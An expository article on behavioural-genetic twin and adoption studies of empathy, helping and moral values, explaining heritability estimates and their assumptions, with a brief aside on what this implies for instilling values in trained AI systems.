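# Twin and Adoption Studies of Prosociality and Moral Values: What They Show About the Inherited Basis of Human Values

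## What heritability measures, and why it enters arguments about human values

Twin and adoption studies are the classic methods of behavioural genetics, the science that relates differences between people to differences in their genes and surroundings. Twin studies compare identical twins with fraternal twins. Adoption studies compare adopted children with their adoptive and biological parents. Researchers first used both methods to study intelligence and mental illness, and later to study traits with a moral side, such as empathy, helping, judgements of right and wrong, and political opinion.

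Most adults keep broadly the same moral commitments for decades. Someone who cares more about fairness than tradition at thirty will probably still do so at fifty. Twin and adoption studies of such traits bear on the old question of how much of that persistence comes from learning and how much from inheritance, through the brain structure, drives and reward signals that develop under genetic control and shape what a person learns to value.

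People's values do persist, though it is easy to overstate how much. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, surveyed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, seven times between 2008 and 2020 about how much they cared about such things as security, power and the welfare of others. For the median person, the rankings of nine values at the start and twelve years later correlated at 0.70, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The researchers also checked, for each value, whether the people who had rated it highest in 2008 still did so in 2020. The average correlation here was only 0.44, but it had already fallen to 0.53 by 2009. Most of the drop from a perfect match therefore occurred within a year, which looks more like noise in the questionnaire than like people changing their minds.

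Whole age groups also change their values as they get older. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, used two long-running German surveys, one of peace activists and one of the general population, and found that values kept changing until about age 40. Success and power became less important, while concern for others and for order and tradition became more important. People can keep the same positions relative to one another during such a change, just as the tallest child in a class can stay the tallest while all the children grow. Twin and adoption studies measure only these relative positions, so they don't show how the whole group changes.

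AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, have taken up the question because developers also try to instil something like values through training. Training uses gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers in small steps until its outputs score well. If people keep their values mainly because inherited mechanisms continue to support them, a trained system without such mechanisms may lose its values when circumstances change. If learning is enough, there is more reason to expect trained values to last. Nate Soares, an alignment researcher, argues in *Niceness is unnatural* that human empathy depends critically on quirks of the human architecture. Experiments on trained systems have not settled the matter. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports an early negative result, in which training one model on aligned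 rather than misaligned documents shifted its scores on tests close to the training material but made no substantial difference on more realistic chat and agent tests.

### Variance and its three parts

Behavioural geneticists start from variance, a measure of how much people differ. It is the average of the squared distances between each person's value and the group average. Four people who are 160, 170, 180 and 190 cm tall have an average height of 175 cm and a variance of 125 square centimetres. If all four were 175 cm tall, the variance would be zero. Variance is less intuitive than a plain average distance, but when several influences act independently, their variances add up to the total, so researchers can describe each influence's share.

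Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population at one time, that is associated with genetic differences between its members. It ranges from 0 to 1. In the essay *Heritability*, Steven Byrnes illustrates it by imagining that everyone in the world had the same DNA. Eye colour would vary much less than it does now, so its worldwide heritability is high. Height would vary somewhat less, so its heritability is medium. Native language would vary just as much, so its heritability is zero.

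Shared environment means the non-genetic influences that make children who grow up in the same family alike. For example, siblings raised in a Spanish-speaking home speak Spanish whatever their genes. An event that siblings both live through counts as shared environment only if it makes them more alike. If a divorce unsettles a girl but not her brother, that effect is not shared. An influence that reaches every family equally, such as a national school curriculum, creates no differences between families and so does not enter the calculation.

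Non-shared environment is everything non-genetic that makes children of the same family differ. For example, one twin may make a friend who later finds her a good job, while her sister does not. The term also covers things not usually called environment. *Genetics of biologically based psychological differences* counts mutations that arise in the body's cells, random epigenetic changes (chemical changes that affect how genes work without altering their sequence) and measurement error. A twin who fills in a questionnaire on a bad day therefore adds to the non-shared environment. Drawing on a 2000 review by the psychologists Eric Turkheimer and Mary Waldron, Byrnes reports that measured differences in how parents, teachers and friends treat siblings, the most obvious place to look, account for almost no detectable part of the differences between them.

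All three shares describe differences between people, not how a trait develops. *The Nature-Nurture Question*, Turkheimer's Noba text for psychology students, uses the standard example of having two arms. Genes direct the growth of arms in every embryo, but people hardly vary in those genes, and accidents account for most of the variation in the number of arms, so the heritability of having two arms is about zero. Divorce, by contrast, is heritable, though nobody thinks there is a gene that produces divorce. If the heritability of empathy in some population is 0.3, then 30% of the variance in empathy there is associated with genetic differences, but this does not mean that 30% of any one person's empathy comes from genes.

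### How twins and adopted children separate the parts

A breeder could separate the effects of genes and upbringing in animals by experiment. Noba describes mating a pair of aggressive dogs and a pair of placid ones, swapping half the puppies between the litters, and seeing whether the puppies grow up to be more like their biological parents or the dogs that raised them. Researchers aren't allowed to do this with children, so they use two situations that arise anyway.

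Identical twins come from one fertilised egg and share nearly all their DNA. Fraternal twins come from two eggs and share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. Both kinds usually grow up together in one home. If genes made no difference to generosity, identical twins would be no more alike in it than fraternal twins. If identical twins are more alike, this suggests that genes matter, and researchers use the size of the difference to calculate heritability. If fraternal twins are more alike than their shared genes would predict, the excess suggests an effect of the shared environment. Differences between identical twins who grew up together come from the non-shared environment. This reasoning depends on the equal environments assumption, which is that other people do not make identical twins more alike by treating them as identical.

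Adoption separates the genes and the home that parents usually provide together. A child adopted soon after birth shares a home with the adoptive parents and their other children, but no more DNA than strangers share. The child shares DNA with the biological parents but, apart from the months in the womb, no surroundings. Likeness to the adoptive family therefore suggests an effect of the shared environment, and likeness to biological parents the child has never met suggests an effect of genes. Adoption is a weaker test than the experiment with the puppies because nobody assigns children to adoptive families at random.

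### Five kinds of outcome and how researchers measure them

A claim that "values" or "morality" are heritable may rest on a study of any of five quite different things.

Empathy has an emotional side, feeling what another person feels, and a cognitive side, understanding what another person feels or thinks. To measure it in young children, researchers often ask the parents or observe the child. For example, an experimenter pretends to have hurt her knee, and an observer codes whether the child looks concerned, asks what is wrong or carries on playing. Adults mostly rate their own empathy. Some tests of cognitive empathy have right and wrong answers, as when people name the emotion in a photograph of a pair of eyes.

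Prosocial behaviour is voluntary action meant to benefit someone else, such as helping, sharing or comforting. Parents and teachers rate it in children, and observers can count instances of it in a playroom. With older participants, researchers add self-reports and money games. In the simplest game, the dictator game, a participant receives a sum and decides how much to give a stranger. A related procedure uses a series of choices between ways of dividing money to measure social value orientation, the weight a person gives to someone else's gain. *Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation* notes that much of the research on social value orientation has relied on students and young adults, so it is a weaker guide to people in middle age.

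Moral judgement is what a person considers right or wrong. Researchers measure it with dilemmas or with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks how much care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity count when the respondent judges an action. Age makes only a small difference to the answers. *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations* (2026) cites a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) of 492,298 participants, in which older people scored slightly higher on every foundation and the average correlation with age was 0.06. A New Zealand study found a larger correlation, 0.21.

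Personal values are more general than judgments about particular acts. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (2025) defines them as broad goals that guide people across situations. Most researchers use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme of ten basic values, which include benevolence, security, achievement and tradition. Smallenbroek and colleagues describe Schwartz's two questionnaires. In the older one, respondents rate 57 value terms from −1 (opposed to their values) to 7 (of supreme importance). This is difficult for children and for anyone who does not think in abstractions, so in a later version respondents read descriptions of fictitious people, such as a woman who wants to be very successful, and say how similar each one is to them.

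Political attitudes are opinions about how a society should run its affairs. Researchers usually measure them by asking people to approve or reject each issue on a list, or to say where they stand between left and right. Nearly all of these measures rely on self-report.

The five overlap, but not closely enough for an estimate of one to stand in for another. A person can feel a stranger's distress keenly and still keep all the money in a dictator game. Estimates also depend on who provides the information. A mother who rates both her twins applies the same standards to both, which can make them look more alike than they are, or she may contrast them, which makes them look less alike. Self-reports reflect how people like to see themselves. A money game measures a real choice, but a single choice is a noisy measure, and the noise is counted as non-shared environment, which lowers the heritability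 estimate.

### A benchmark for human traits in general

In 2015 Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, in *Fifty Years of Twin Studies*, pooled virtually every twin study of human traits that had appeared between 1958 and 2012. They had 2,748 publications, 17,804 traits and more than 14 million twin pairs, or about 2.2 million after they corrected for studies that measured several traits in the same twins. The average heritability was 0.49 and the average shared environment 0.17, which leaves about a third of the variance for the non-shared environment. Identical twins correlated at 0.64 on average and fraternal twins at 0.34. (A heritability worked out directly from those two correlations would be nearer 0.6. The researchers trace the gap to the way individual studies choose between statistical models.)

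The result surprised few people in the field. According to *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics*, a 1978 review of 30 twin studies of intelligence had already found an average heritability of 46%. In *The Heritability of Everything*, Turkheimer (2015) admired the work but said that the result "just isn't news". He also warned that the difference between heritabilities of around 0.7 for eye conditions and 0.3 for attitudes is hard to interpret, partly because researchers can measure some traits far more reliably than others. Identical twins will seldom match each other more closely on a test than one person matches herself when she takes it twice. Twin researchers could allow for this by testing people twice, but Polderman and colleagues found that few report such a check alongside their heritability estimates.

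Average heritability also varies between datasets. For diseases, *Mapping the heritability of disease* (2026) found a mean of 0.445 in Danish twins, compared with 0.593 in the database that Polderman and colleagues built.

The traits in that database fall into 28 domains, from eyes, skin and skeleton to personality and social attitudes. Psychiatric, metabolic and cognitive traits make up 62% of them. Body weight, height, depression, conduct disorders and the use of alcohol and tobacco are among the most studied. The twins came from 39 countries, but about a third of the studies used American samples, and less than 6% used samples from Africa, South America or Asia.

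Only 120 of the 9,568 identical-twin correlations behind the average heritability of 0.49 come from the domain that Polderman and colleagues label Social Values. That domain has one of the three lowest heritabilities, and its shared-environment estimate of 0.27 is well above the average across all traits. Identical twins correlated at 0.49 on these traits and fraternal twins at 0.41, a gap of 0.08, compared with 0.30 across all traits. With only 45 correlations behind the fraternal figure and a standard error of 0.06, the true gap could be much wider or close to zero. The average heritability of 0.49 is a fair yardstick for human traits at large, but anyone who quotes it as the heritability of human values is using a number that comes almost entirely from other traits.

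## Estimating genetic and environmental shares from twins

To estimate heritability, twin researchers measure a trait, such as willingness to help strangers, in a few hundred pairs of twins. They then calculate the correlation between twins' scores separately for identical (monozygotic) and fraternal (dizygotic) pairs, and label the two correlations rMZ and rDZ. Calculating heritability from these correlations takes only a few lines of algebra, but judging whether the result is believable is harder because the algebra relies on assumptions about parents, genes and upbringing that are never exactly true.

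### From two correlations to three shares

The ACE model, the standard twin model, treats each person's score as the sum of three independent parts. A is the additive genetic part, in which each gene variant adds or subtracts a fixed amount regardless of the person's other variants. C is the shared, or "common", environment, and E is the non-shared environment. The three parts' shares of the total variance add up to 1.

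The correlation between two relatives then equals the share of the variance that comes from influences they have in common. Identical twins who grow up together have all of A and all of C in common. Fraternal twins have all of C in common but, on average, only half of A. So:

rMZ = A + C

rDZ = A/2 + C

Subtracting the second line from the first removes C and leaves half of A. Doubling the difference therefore gives A, and the other two shares follow:

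A = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

C = 2rDZ − rMZ

E = 1 − rMZ

These are Falconer's formulas, named after the geneticist Douglas Falconer. Suppose identical twins correlate at 0.50 in helpfulness and fraternal twins at 0.30. The difference is 0.20, so A is 0.40. C is 0.60 − 0.50, or 0.10, and E is the remaining 0.50.

Doubling a difference doubles its error, so heritability estimates are much less precise than the correlations used to calculate them. With 500 pairs of each kind, the 95% interval for A in this example runs from about 0.19 to 0.61. The interval for C runs from about −0.07 to 0.27, which includes zero, so the shared environment may have no effect. Halving the width of these intervals would take four times as many twins.

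Estimates from real data can be just as unstable. Falconer's formula gives a heritability of only 0.16 when applied to the average correlations for social values in the collection by Polderman and colleagues. But *Heritability and social interaction in labor market outcomes* (Card, Rothstein and Yi, 2026), a study of twins' earnings, gives the average heritability for social values as 0.31. This gap is a reason to distrust any single heritability estimate for this kind of trait.

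### Fitting a model, and dropping parts of it

Most researchers now use structural equation modelling instead of Falconer's formulas. They write equations for how the hidden quantities A, C and E would produce the measured scores, and a computer searches for the values that make the observed data most probable. For one trait and two kinds of twins, the answer is nearly the same as Falconer's. Structural equation modelling also lets researchers check whether identical and fraternal twins have the same average and spread, estimate separate shares for men and women, and analyse several traits, ages or kinds of relatives together.

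The usual fitting method relies on scores that follow a bell curve. Many questionnaires don't produce one, because most people give the same answer to most items. *Genetic and Environmental Variation in Continuous Phenotypes* covers this problem in the ABCD Study, a large American study of children's development. Scores that don't follow a bell curve tend to make the twin correlations too low, which lowers the estimates of genetic and shared-environment effects and raises E.

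Researchers also test whether they need all three parts by fitting a simpler model without C, known as the AE model, and keeping it if it does not fit significantly worse. In the example with 500 pairs of each kind, the AE model passes this test. But A now has to account for the likeness that C explained before, so its estimate rises from 0.40 to about 0.51, and its 95% interval narrows to about 0.45 to 0.58. If the true heritability is 0.40, the new estimate looks more precise, but its interval excludes the true value.

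The test is weak. A study of this size would detect a real C of 0.10 only about one time in five, and it would take roughly 3,000 pairs of each kind to detect it four times in five. The pseudonymous blogger Cremieux Recueil, who generally defends twin research, also complains that small samples often lead researchers to fix a real C at zero and then conclude that it is zero.

With 100 pairs of each kind, even a model with no genetic effects passes the test, putting C at 0.40 and heritability at zero. The same two correlations can therefore be reported as a heritability of 0, 0.40 or 0.51, depending on which model the researchers keep. The full model's estimates, with their intervals, are much more informative than a statement that C "was not significant".

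### Fraternal twins who share more, or less, than half

Falconer's formulas put the genetic correlation between fraternal twins at 0.5, which assumes that people choose partners at random. In practice, people tend to have children with partners who resemble them. When both parents carry variants that favour the same trait, their children are more likely to inherit similar sets, and the genetic correlation between fraternal twins rises above 0.5. Identical twins share all their variants regardless, so their genetic correlation stays at 1.

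If the fraternal figure is really 0.6, the gap between the two twin correlations is 0.4 times A instead of half of A. Dividing 0.20 by 0.4 gives A = 0.50, so C = 0. The original estimate of 0.10 for the shared environment came entirely from the resemblance between parents. Assortative mating of this kind makes twin studies understate A and overstate C.

The size of the error depends on the trait. Card and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.14 between spouses' polygenic scores for education, which are totals of the measured DNA variants associated with schooling. If the genetic influences on earnings were equally alike in spouses, the genetic correlation between fraternal twins would be 0.57, and Card and colleagues' heritability estimates would rise by 16%. Wolfram and Morris (2023), in *Conventional twin studies overestimate the environmental differences between families*, found a larger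 error for education. In 13 published samples for which spouses' correlations were available, the standard method had put A too low and C too high by an average of 16 to 17 percentage points. Spouses also resemble each other closely in their politics, so the problem matters for political attitudes too.

Some genetic effects have the opposite result. If a variant matters only in combination with another, a fraternal twin who inherits just one of the two gets none of the effect. Identical twins share all their combinations of variants. Fraternal twins, like other siblings, share about half of their variants but only about a quarter of the pairs, as *Heritability* points out, and still fewer of the larger combinations.

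Take correlations of 0.50 and 0.20. Falconer's formulas now give A = 0.60 and C = −0.10, and a negative share of the variance is impossible. The usual response is to replace C with D, the non-additive genetic part, which gives the ADE model:

rMZ = A + D

rDZ = A/2 + D/4

Solving these gives A = 0.30 and D = 0.20. Geneticists call the genetic total, 0.50, broad-sense heritability, and it measures how much all genetic differences matter. The additive part alone, 0.30, is the narrow-sense heritability, which is a better guide to how closely children will resemble their parents.

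Two twin correlations are not enough to estimate C and D together, and each can mask the other. If A and D are both 0.20 and C is 0.10, identical twins will correlate at 0.50 and fraternal twins at 0.25, and the ACE model will return A = 0.50 and C = 0. A heritability of one half with no effect of family is a very common result for adult traits, but a mixture of non-additive genetic effects and real family influence would also produce it. Distinguishing these possibilities requires data from other relatives. Non-additive effects are also one proposed explanation for the gap between twin and DNA estimates of heritability.

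The remaining genetic complications mostly raise the estimate of C. All children of one mother receive the same mitochondrial DNA, a small set of genes outside the cell nucleus, so any effect it has adds equally to the similarity of fraternal and identical twins. Differences in ancestry between families have much the same effect.

### Noise and raters

Part of the E of 0.50 in the first example is measurement error. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, 80% of the variance in scores reflects real differences and 20% is noise. Noise makes twins' scores differ, so 0.20 of the 0.50 is error, and 0.30 is left for friends, accidents and everything else that makes twins different. As shares of the real differences alone, A would be 0.50, C about 0.13 and E about 0.38.

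Error can also be systematic. Some mothers are lenient raters and others are strict, and this adds the same amount to both correlations. If it adds 0.10, the correlations without it would be 0.40 and 0.20, which give A = 0.40 and C = 0. The apparent effect of growing up in the same home would then come entirely from differences in how mothers rate their children.

A mother who instead exaggerates the differences between her twins will find more to exaggerate if they are fraternal. If this lowered the fraternal correlation from 0.35 to 0.30 and left the identical correlation at 0.50, the true shares would be A = 0.30 and C = 0.20, but the estimated heritability would be 0.40.

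The obvious remedy is a second rater. If a mother and a teacher both rate each child, a model can separate what they agree on from what is specific to each. This is only a partial remedy, because a child may really behave differently at school. Self-reports avoid having one person rate both twins, but a tendency to describe oneself favourably may be heritable, in which case it counts towards A.

### The dispute over equal environments

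If identical twins are more alike partly because people treat them more alike, Falconer's formulas count the effect of that treatment as genetic. Suppose the treatment raises the identical-twin correlation from 0.45 to 0.50, while the fraternal correlation stays at 0.30. Removing its effect lowers the heritability estimate (A) from 0.40 to 0.30 and raises the shared-environment estimate (C) from 0.10 to 0.15. Each 0.01 that the treatment adds to the identical-twin correlation adds 0.02 to A, so it would have to add 0.20 to account for the whole estimate of 0.40.

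Identical twins have more similar surroundings than fraternal twins, but that alone does not violate the equal environments assumption. A difference in treatment matters only if it affects the trait, and being dressed alike probably does little to make two people equally honest. The cause of the treatment matters too. *Heritability* gives the example of a child whose genes make her strong-willed, which leads her parents to be stricter, which in turn makes her anxious as an adult. (Its author uses this only as an illustration and doesn't believe that strictness has this effect.) Identical twins would provoke similar strictness more often than fraternal twins would, but genes would still be affecting anxiety through the parents' response, and an adoption study would count that effect as genetic too. The assumption fails only when twins are treated more alike because they are identical, rather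 than because of how each of them behaves.

Researchers can test the equal environments assumption with twins whose parents are wrong about whether they are identical or fraternal. If identical twins are more alike because their parents treat them more alike, resemblance should depend on which type the parents believe the twins to be, rather than on their actual type, as it should if genes are responsible. Conley and Rauscher use misclassified twins to estimate the bias in heritability models in *The Equal Environments Assumption in the Postgenomic Age*. *Heritability* quotes Turkheimer's view that such tests generally support the assumption as at least reasonable. He adds that its doubtful validity is a reason "not to obsess over the second decimals of heritability coefficients".

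These tests are limited because mistaken pairs are uncommon, and identical twins whom everybody takes for fraternal probably look or act less alike than most identical twins. The tests also don't cover similarity that is unrelated to the label, such as the effect of growing up with someone who has the same face. Felson (2013) reviewed the wider evidence and judged that it largely supported the assumption, but noted critics' complaint that researchers had not measured environmental similarity well.

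Criminologists had an unusually fierce argument about these assumptions. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Heritability Studies*, Burt and Simons (2014) called for an end to heritability studies of crime. They argued that violations of the assumptions make estimates of heritability too high and estimates of environmental effects too low, and that genes and environments are too entangled to separate. In *Mathematical Proof Is Not Minutiae and Irreducible Complexity Is Not a Theory*, Wright, Barnes and colleagues (2015) replied that Burt and Simons had left out most of the more than 60 studies that tested the equal environments assumption. Burt and Simons had said in an online supplement that they focused on articles that found evidence against it. Wright and colleagues also reported simulations in which the biases were small or mostly cancelled out.

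The biases can nearly cancel, as the running example shows. If fraternal twins have a genetic correlation of 0.6 and special treatment adds 0.05 to the identical twins' correlation, A is about 0.38, close to the simple formula's 0.40. But this depends on the sizes chosen. If special treatment adds 0.10 instead, A is 0.25. Algebra can show the direction of each bias, but its size has to be estimated from data, so simulations can't show that the biases cancel for crime or generosity.

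Wright and colleagues make the stronger argument about entanglement. Researchers can estimate how much of the variation in a population is associated with genetic differences, even though nobody can say how much of one person's conduct comes from genes. Turkheimer, whom Burt and Simons had cited in support, also objected to their argument. In Genetics Human Agency's *The Criminology Debate*, he calls it wishful thinking to dismiss behavioural genetics because of doubts about heritability coefficients. He thinks twin studies are most useful for testing whether one thing causes another when researchers can't assign people at random.

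The psychologist Jay Joseph has criticised twin studies since 1998 and rejects the method entirely. Joseph (2013) urged political scientists to discard genetic interpretations of twin data, and Joseph (2026), *It's Time to Abandon the Classical Twin Method*, extends the demand to behaviour and psychiatric conditions in general. He argues that until the mid-1960s twin researchers assumed that both kinds of twins had roughly equal environments, and that they later redefined the assumption. He also objects that heritability began as a tool for animal breeders, who could control their animals' conditions, whereas twin researchers neither control nor observe the homes where their subjects grew up. In Mad in America's *The Long-Disputed Science of Twin Studies*, he says the only valid test of the assumption is whether the environments are in fact roughly equal. He holds that they almost never are,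 and concludes that comparing the two kinds of twins supports no genetic interpretation.

Joseph's opponents have answered some of his criticisms. Bouchard (2023) replied to the claim that identical twins are not perfectly identical genetically by saying that researchers stopped assuming they were long ago, and that small genetic differences would make twin studies underestimate genetic influence. Turkheimer, replying to Joseph's review of his book, pointed out that biologists apply the same quantitative genetics to yeast and fruit flies without controversy. This defends the mathematics but doesn't answer Joseph's point about control, because a laboratory can standardise a fly's surroundings.

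Joseph's yes-or-no test is too strict, because it would reject a twin study over a difference in surroundings that had no effect on the trait. His objection that the modern version of the assumption is hard to test is stronger. Researchers can't check that the relevant environments are equal without knowing which ones are relevant, and nobody has such a list for kindness or fairness. Twin studies may well overestimate the heritability of social traits, and we can't tell by how much from twin data alone.

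### Twins who influence each other

Twins may also become alike because one influences the other. If a woman starts volunteering at a food bank and persuades her identical twin to join, the two will have similar scores on a measure of helping, even if genes played no part. Identical twins are often closer than fraternal twins, so this influence could also raise the estimate of A and lower the estimate of C.

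Card and colleagues looked for an effect of this kind in the earnings of 44,500 American twin pairs born between 1983 and 1990. Their census and payroll records didn't show which twins were identical, so they compared same-sex twins, some of whom are identical, with opposite-sex twins, who are all fraternal. Earnings correlated at 0.54 for same-sex twins and 0.32 for opposite-sex twins. Some of this gap could arise because families treat sons and daughters differently, so they subtracted the corresponding gap among non-twin siblings, which left 0.105. About 59% of the same-sex twins would be identical, and fraternal twins share half of A, so they divided 0.105 by 0.59 × 0.5 to get a heritability of 0.36.

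They then checked whether twins had worked at the same firm. Among same-sex twins, 11.4% of pairs had, compared with 5.7% of ordinary same-sex sibling pairs and 3.8% of opposite-sex twin pairs. When the researchers excluded all pairs with a firm in common, the heritability of earnings fell from 0.36 to 0.31. The heritability of the premium that a firm pays to everyone who works there changed most, falling from 0.21 to 0.07, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

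Card and colleagues regard the lower figures as the best estimates. They may be slightly too low, because removing pairs who ended up in the same place also removes some who did so because of inherited talents or tastes. The finding is still a strong reason for caution in studies of values, because people can adopt a twin's opinions and habits of giving more easily than they can get a job at the twin's firm, and surveys seldom allow researchers to remove pairs who influenced each other in this way.

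### When genes and environments go together

The ACE model treats genes and environments as independent. In practice they often correlate, and the effect on the estimates depends on how the correlation arises.

Generous parents may pass on genetic variants that favour generosity and also bring up their children to share. Both kinds of twins get their genes and upbringing from the same parents, so this link adds the same amount to both correlations. It cancels out when one correlation is subtracted from the other, and is counted in C. *How to estimate heritability*, a guide for epidemiologists, also assigns the effects of parents' genes on children through upbringing to C, as long as both kinds of twins experience those effects similarly.

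Children also choose their surroundings and influence how people respond to them. A friendly girl attracts friendly companions, who make her friendlier still. Her identical twin is more likely than a fraternal twin to do the same, so the companions' effect counts towards A. A is therefore a valid measure of how far differences between people go with genes, but it doesn't show what genes would do without help from the surroundings.

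In theory, the problem could be large. Conley and Rauscher cite a 1979 paper by the economist Arthur Goldberger, which showed that a researcher could get an estimated heritability of IQ of zero or close to one by varying the assumed relation between genes and environments.

Gene-environment interaction means that the same genes have different effects in different surroundings. For example, a variant might make children more generous only in homes where parents encourage sharing. Identical twins share both the variant and the home, so they share the effect completely, while fraternal twins share the home but not always the variant. Additive genes produce the same pattern, so interaction between genes and the shared environment raises A. If the variant worked only in children who happened to meet a generous friend, identical twins would often differ, and the interaction would raise E instead.

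Wright and colleagues conclude that interactions are equally likely to inflate heritability and environmental estimates. That doesn't follow from the algebra, which doesn't show how common each kind of interaction is. Their point that many reported interactions have failed to replicate is more persuasive. For education at least, there is some evidence that interaction with the family is minor. *Heritability* cites a 2020 adoption study in which the biological and environmental effects of parents simply added together.

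### Adding other relatives

Two correlations are enough to estimate only a few unknowns, so extended twin family designs obtain more correlations by adding twins' parents, siblings, partners or children. According to *Familial Resemblance of Borderline Personality Disorder Features*, these extra relatives help researchers distinguish A from D, which is difficult with twins alone, and study how couples come to resemble each other.

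If a woman has an identical twin sister, her children are as closely related genetically to their aunt as to their mother, but their mother brought them up. If they resemble their mother more than their aunt, this suggests that the mother's behaviour affected them. *The estimation of environmental and genetic parental influences* describes this comparison as part of the evidence for vertical transmission, the influence of a parent's own trait on the child.

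Data on twins' partners help researchers study assortative mating, the tendency of partners to resemble each other. People may choose partners for a trait itself, or they may resemble their partners because they marry within the same town and social class. The second process, social homogamy, needn't make couples genetically alike. Sunde and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding indirect assortative mating and its intergenerational consequences for educational attainment*, distinguish the two processes by studying the partners of identical twins, fraternal twins and ordinary siblings. If resemblance between partners were purely social, people would resemble their twin's partner equally closely whether the twins were identical or fraternal.

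Researchers have applied several of these designs to education, which is easy to record and runs in families for many reasons. The geneticist Sasha Gusev compares the results in *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear*. Wolfram and Morris studied 982 families in Germany, Sunde and colleagues studied families in Norway, and Bingley, Cappellari and Tatsiramos (2023) studied families in Denmark in *On the Origins of Socio-Economic Inequalities*.

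| Study | Heritability of education before the extension | After adding relatives or relaxing assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfram and Morris, Germany | 34% | 51% if people choose partners for education itself; 36% if resemblance is social |
| Sunde and colleagues, Norway | 50% | 44% with partners; 41% for parents and 39% for children when the twins' children are included |
| Bingley and colleagues, Denmark | 41%, already adjusted for assortative mating | 10% without the equal environments assumption |

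Accounting for assortative mating raised the German estimates and lowered the Norwegian ones, so the studies disagree even about the direction of the bias. In the Danish study, Bingley and colleagues allowed identical twins to have environments of their own. Their model attributed most of the heritability to the shared environment instead, raising the latter's share from 18% to 49%. This required a different assumption, that twins share as much of their environment with their nieces and nephews as the twins' spouses do with theirs. An identical twin may well be closer to a sister's children than this allows. When the researchers estimated the model on half of the families, it did predict the correlations in the other half.

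Such models had produced low estimates by 1979. Gusev describes work from that year in which Cloninger, Rice and Reich combined American IQ data from twins, siblings, adoptees, parents and spouses. The twin data alone gave a heritability of 0.56, while the full set gave 0.33, with another 0.27 for cultural transmission from parents to children. The work also showed that cultural transmission in families can look just like genetic inheritance unless the data include families separated by adoption or fostering.

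None of these figures can be applied directly to empathy or moral values. Education depends on money, schools and decisions that twins may make together, so it is probably one of the harder traits to study with the classical method. But a fall in the estimate from 41% to 10% on one country's data is much larger than the sampling error in published intervals. Heritability estimates for social traits based only on twins have a further margin of error that these intervals leave out, and the extended designs give the best idea of its size.

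### Splitting stability over time

Researchers can use a single survey of twins to estimate how much of the difference between people is associated with genetic differences, but not to explain why people keep their positions relative to one another over the years. To study that, they survey the same twins more than once. They can then calculate the key correlation, which is between one twin's score at the first survey and the other twin's score at the second.

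Suppose researchers measure helpfulness at 20 and again at 30, and at both ages the correlation is again 0.50 for identical twins and 0.30 for fraternal twins. People's own scores at the two ages correlate at 0.60. One twin's score at 20 correlates with the other's at 30 at 0.40 for identical twins and 0.22 for fraternal twins. By Falconer's logic, the genetic contribution to stability is twice the difference between 0.40 and 0.22, or 0.36. The remaining 0.04 of the 0.40 comes from the shared environment. The other 0.20 of the 0.60 comes from experiences that only one twin had and that still made a difference ten years later.

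Genes thus account for 60% of the stability, although heritability is only 40% at each age. The first figure is higher largely because much of E consists of passing moods and errors, which don't recur and so can't contribute to stability. The genetic correlation, which measures how far the same genetic influences are at work at both ages, is 0.36 divided by 0.40, or 0.90, so few new genetic influences appear in between.

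Longitudinal twin studies rest on all the assumptions of the ordinary twin method. If identical twins stay in closer touch than fraternal twins and help maintain each other's habits, the estimated genetic share of stability will be too high. The genetic share can also include effects of the environments people choose. Someone whose temperament leads her to choose kind friends and a caring job, year after year, may stay helpful because of the friends and the job, yet her stability will add to the genetic share. A large genetic share therefore does not mean that genes fixed a person's helpfulness by the age of 20.

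## Reading the twin evidence on empathy and helping

In *The genetic and environmental origins of emotional and cognitive empathy* (2020), Abramson and colleagues pooled 13 twin studies of emotional empathy and 15 of cognitive empathy. They estimated heritability at 48.3% for emotional empathy (interval 41.3% to 50.6%) and 26.9% for cognitive empathy (interval 18.1% to 35.8%). Emotional empathy is therefore about as heritable as the average trait in the collection by Polderman and colleagues, and cognitive empathy is much less heritable.

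On tests of cognitive empathy with right and wrong answers, the shared environment accounted for 11.9% of the variance, with an interval of 2.6% to 21.0%. Schapira, Elfenbein and colleagues also found a shared-environment effect when seven-year-old twins judged emotions from faces and voices (*Shared environment effects on children's emotion recognition*, 2019). Perhaps some families talk about feelings more than others, and their children learn to name emotions earlier as a result.

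The gap between the heritability of emotional empathy (48%) and that of cognitive empathy (27%) is too wide to be sampling error, but it may come partly from the measures. A person's feelings can't be scored as right or wrong, so studies of emotional empathy rely heavily on questionnaires, while many studies of cognitive empathy use short tests. If the questionnaires had a reliability of 0.85 and the tests 0.60, dividing each heritability by the reliability would give 57% for emotional empathy and 45% for cognitive empathy, narrowing the gap from 21 to 12 percentage points. These reliabilities are invented, but differences of that size are common in psychology.

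Abramson and colleagues also examined whether the results depend on the participants' age and the method of measurement. Studies that follow the same children for years, or measure them in two ways, show that both age and method can change the estimates a great deal.

### Empathy from 14 months to three years

Knafo, Zahn-Waxler and colleagues (2008), in *The Developmental Origins of a Disposition Toward Empathy*, observed 409 pairs of twins in Colorado, 230 identical and 179 fraternal, at 14, 20, 24 and 36 months. At each age the child's mother and a female examiner each pretended to get hurt, once at home and once in the laboratory. For example, the examiner pretended to shut her finger in a suitcase, then rubbed it and moaned for half a minute. The other twin was out of the room.

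Observers scored the children from videotape. For emotional empathy, they rated signs of concern, from a slightly furrowed brow to sustained sadness and sympathetic cooing. For cognitive empathy, they rated attempts to work out what had happened, such as looking from the finger to the woman's face or asking "Does it hurt?" A different observer scored each twin in a pair, so one observer's leniency could not make the twins' scores more similar.

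Heritability rose between 14 and 36 months because fraternal twins became less alike, while identical twins hardly changed. At 14 months, the average correlation was 0.35 for identical twins and 0.32 for fraternal twins, which implies almost no genetic effect. At 36 months, it was 0.33 for identical twins and 0.19 for fraternal twins.

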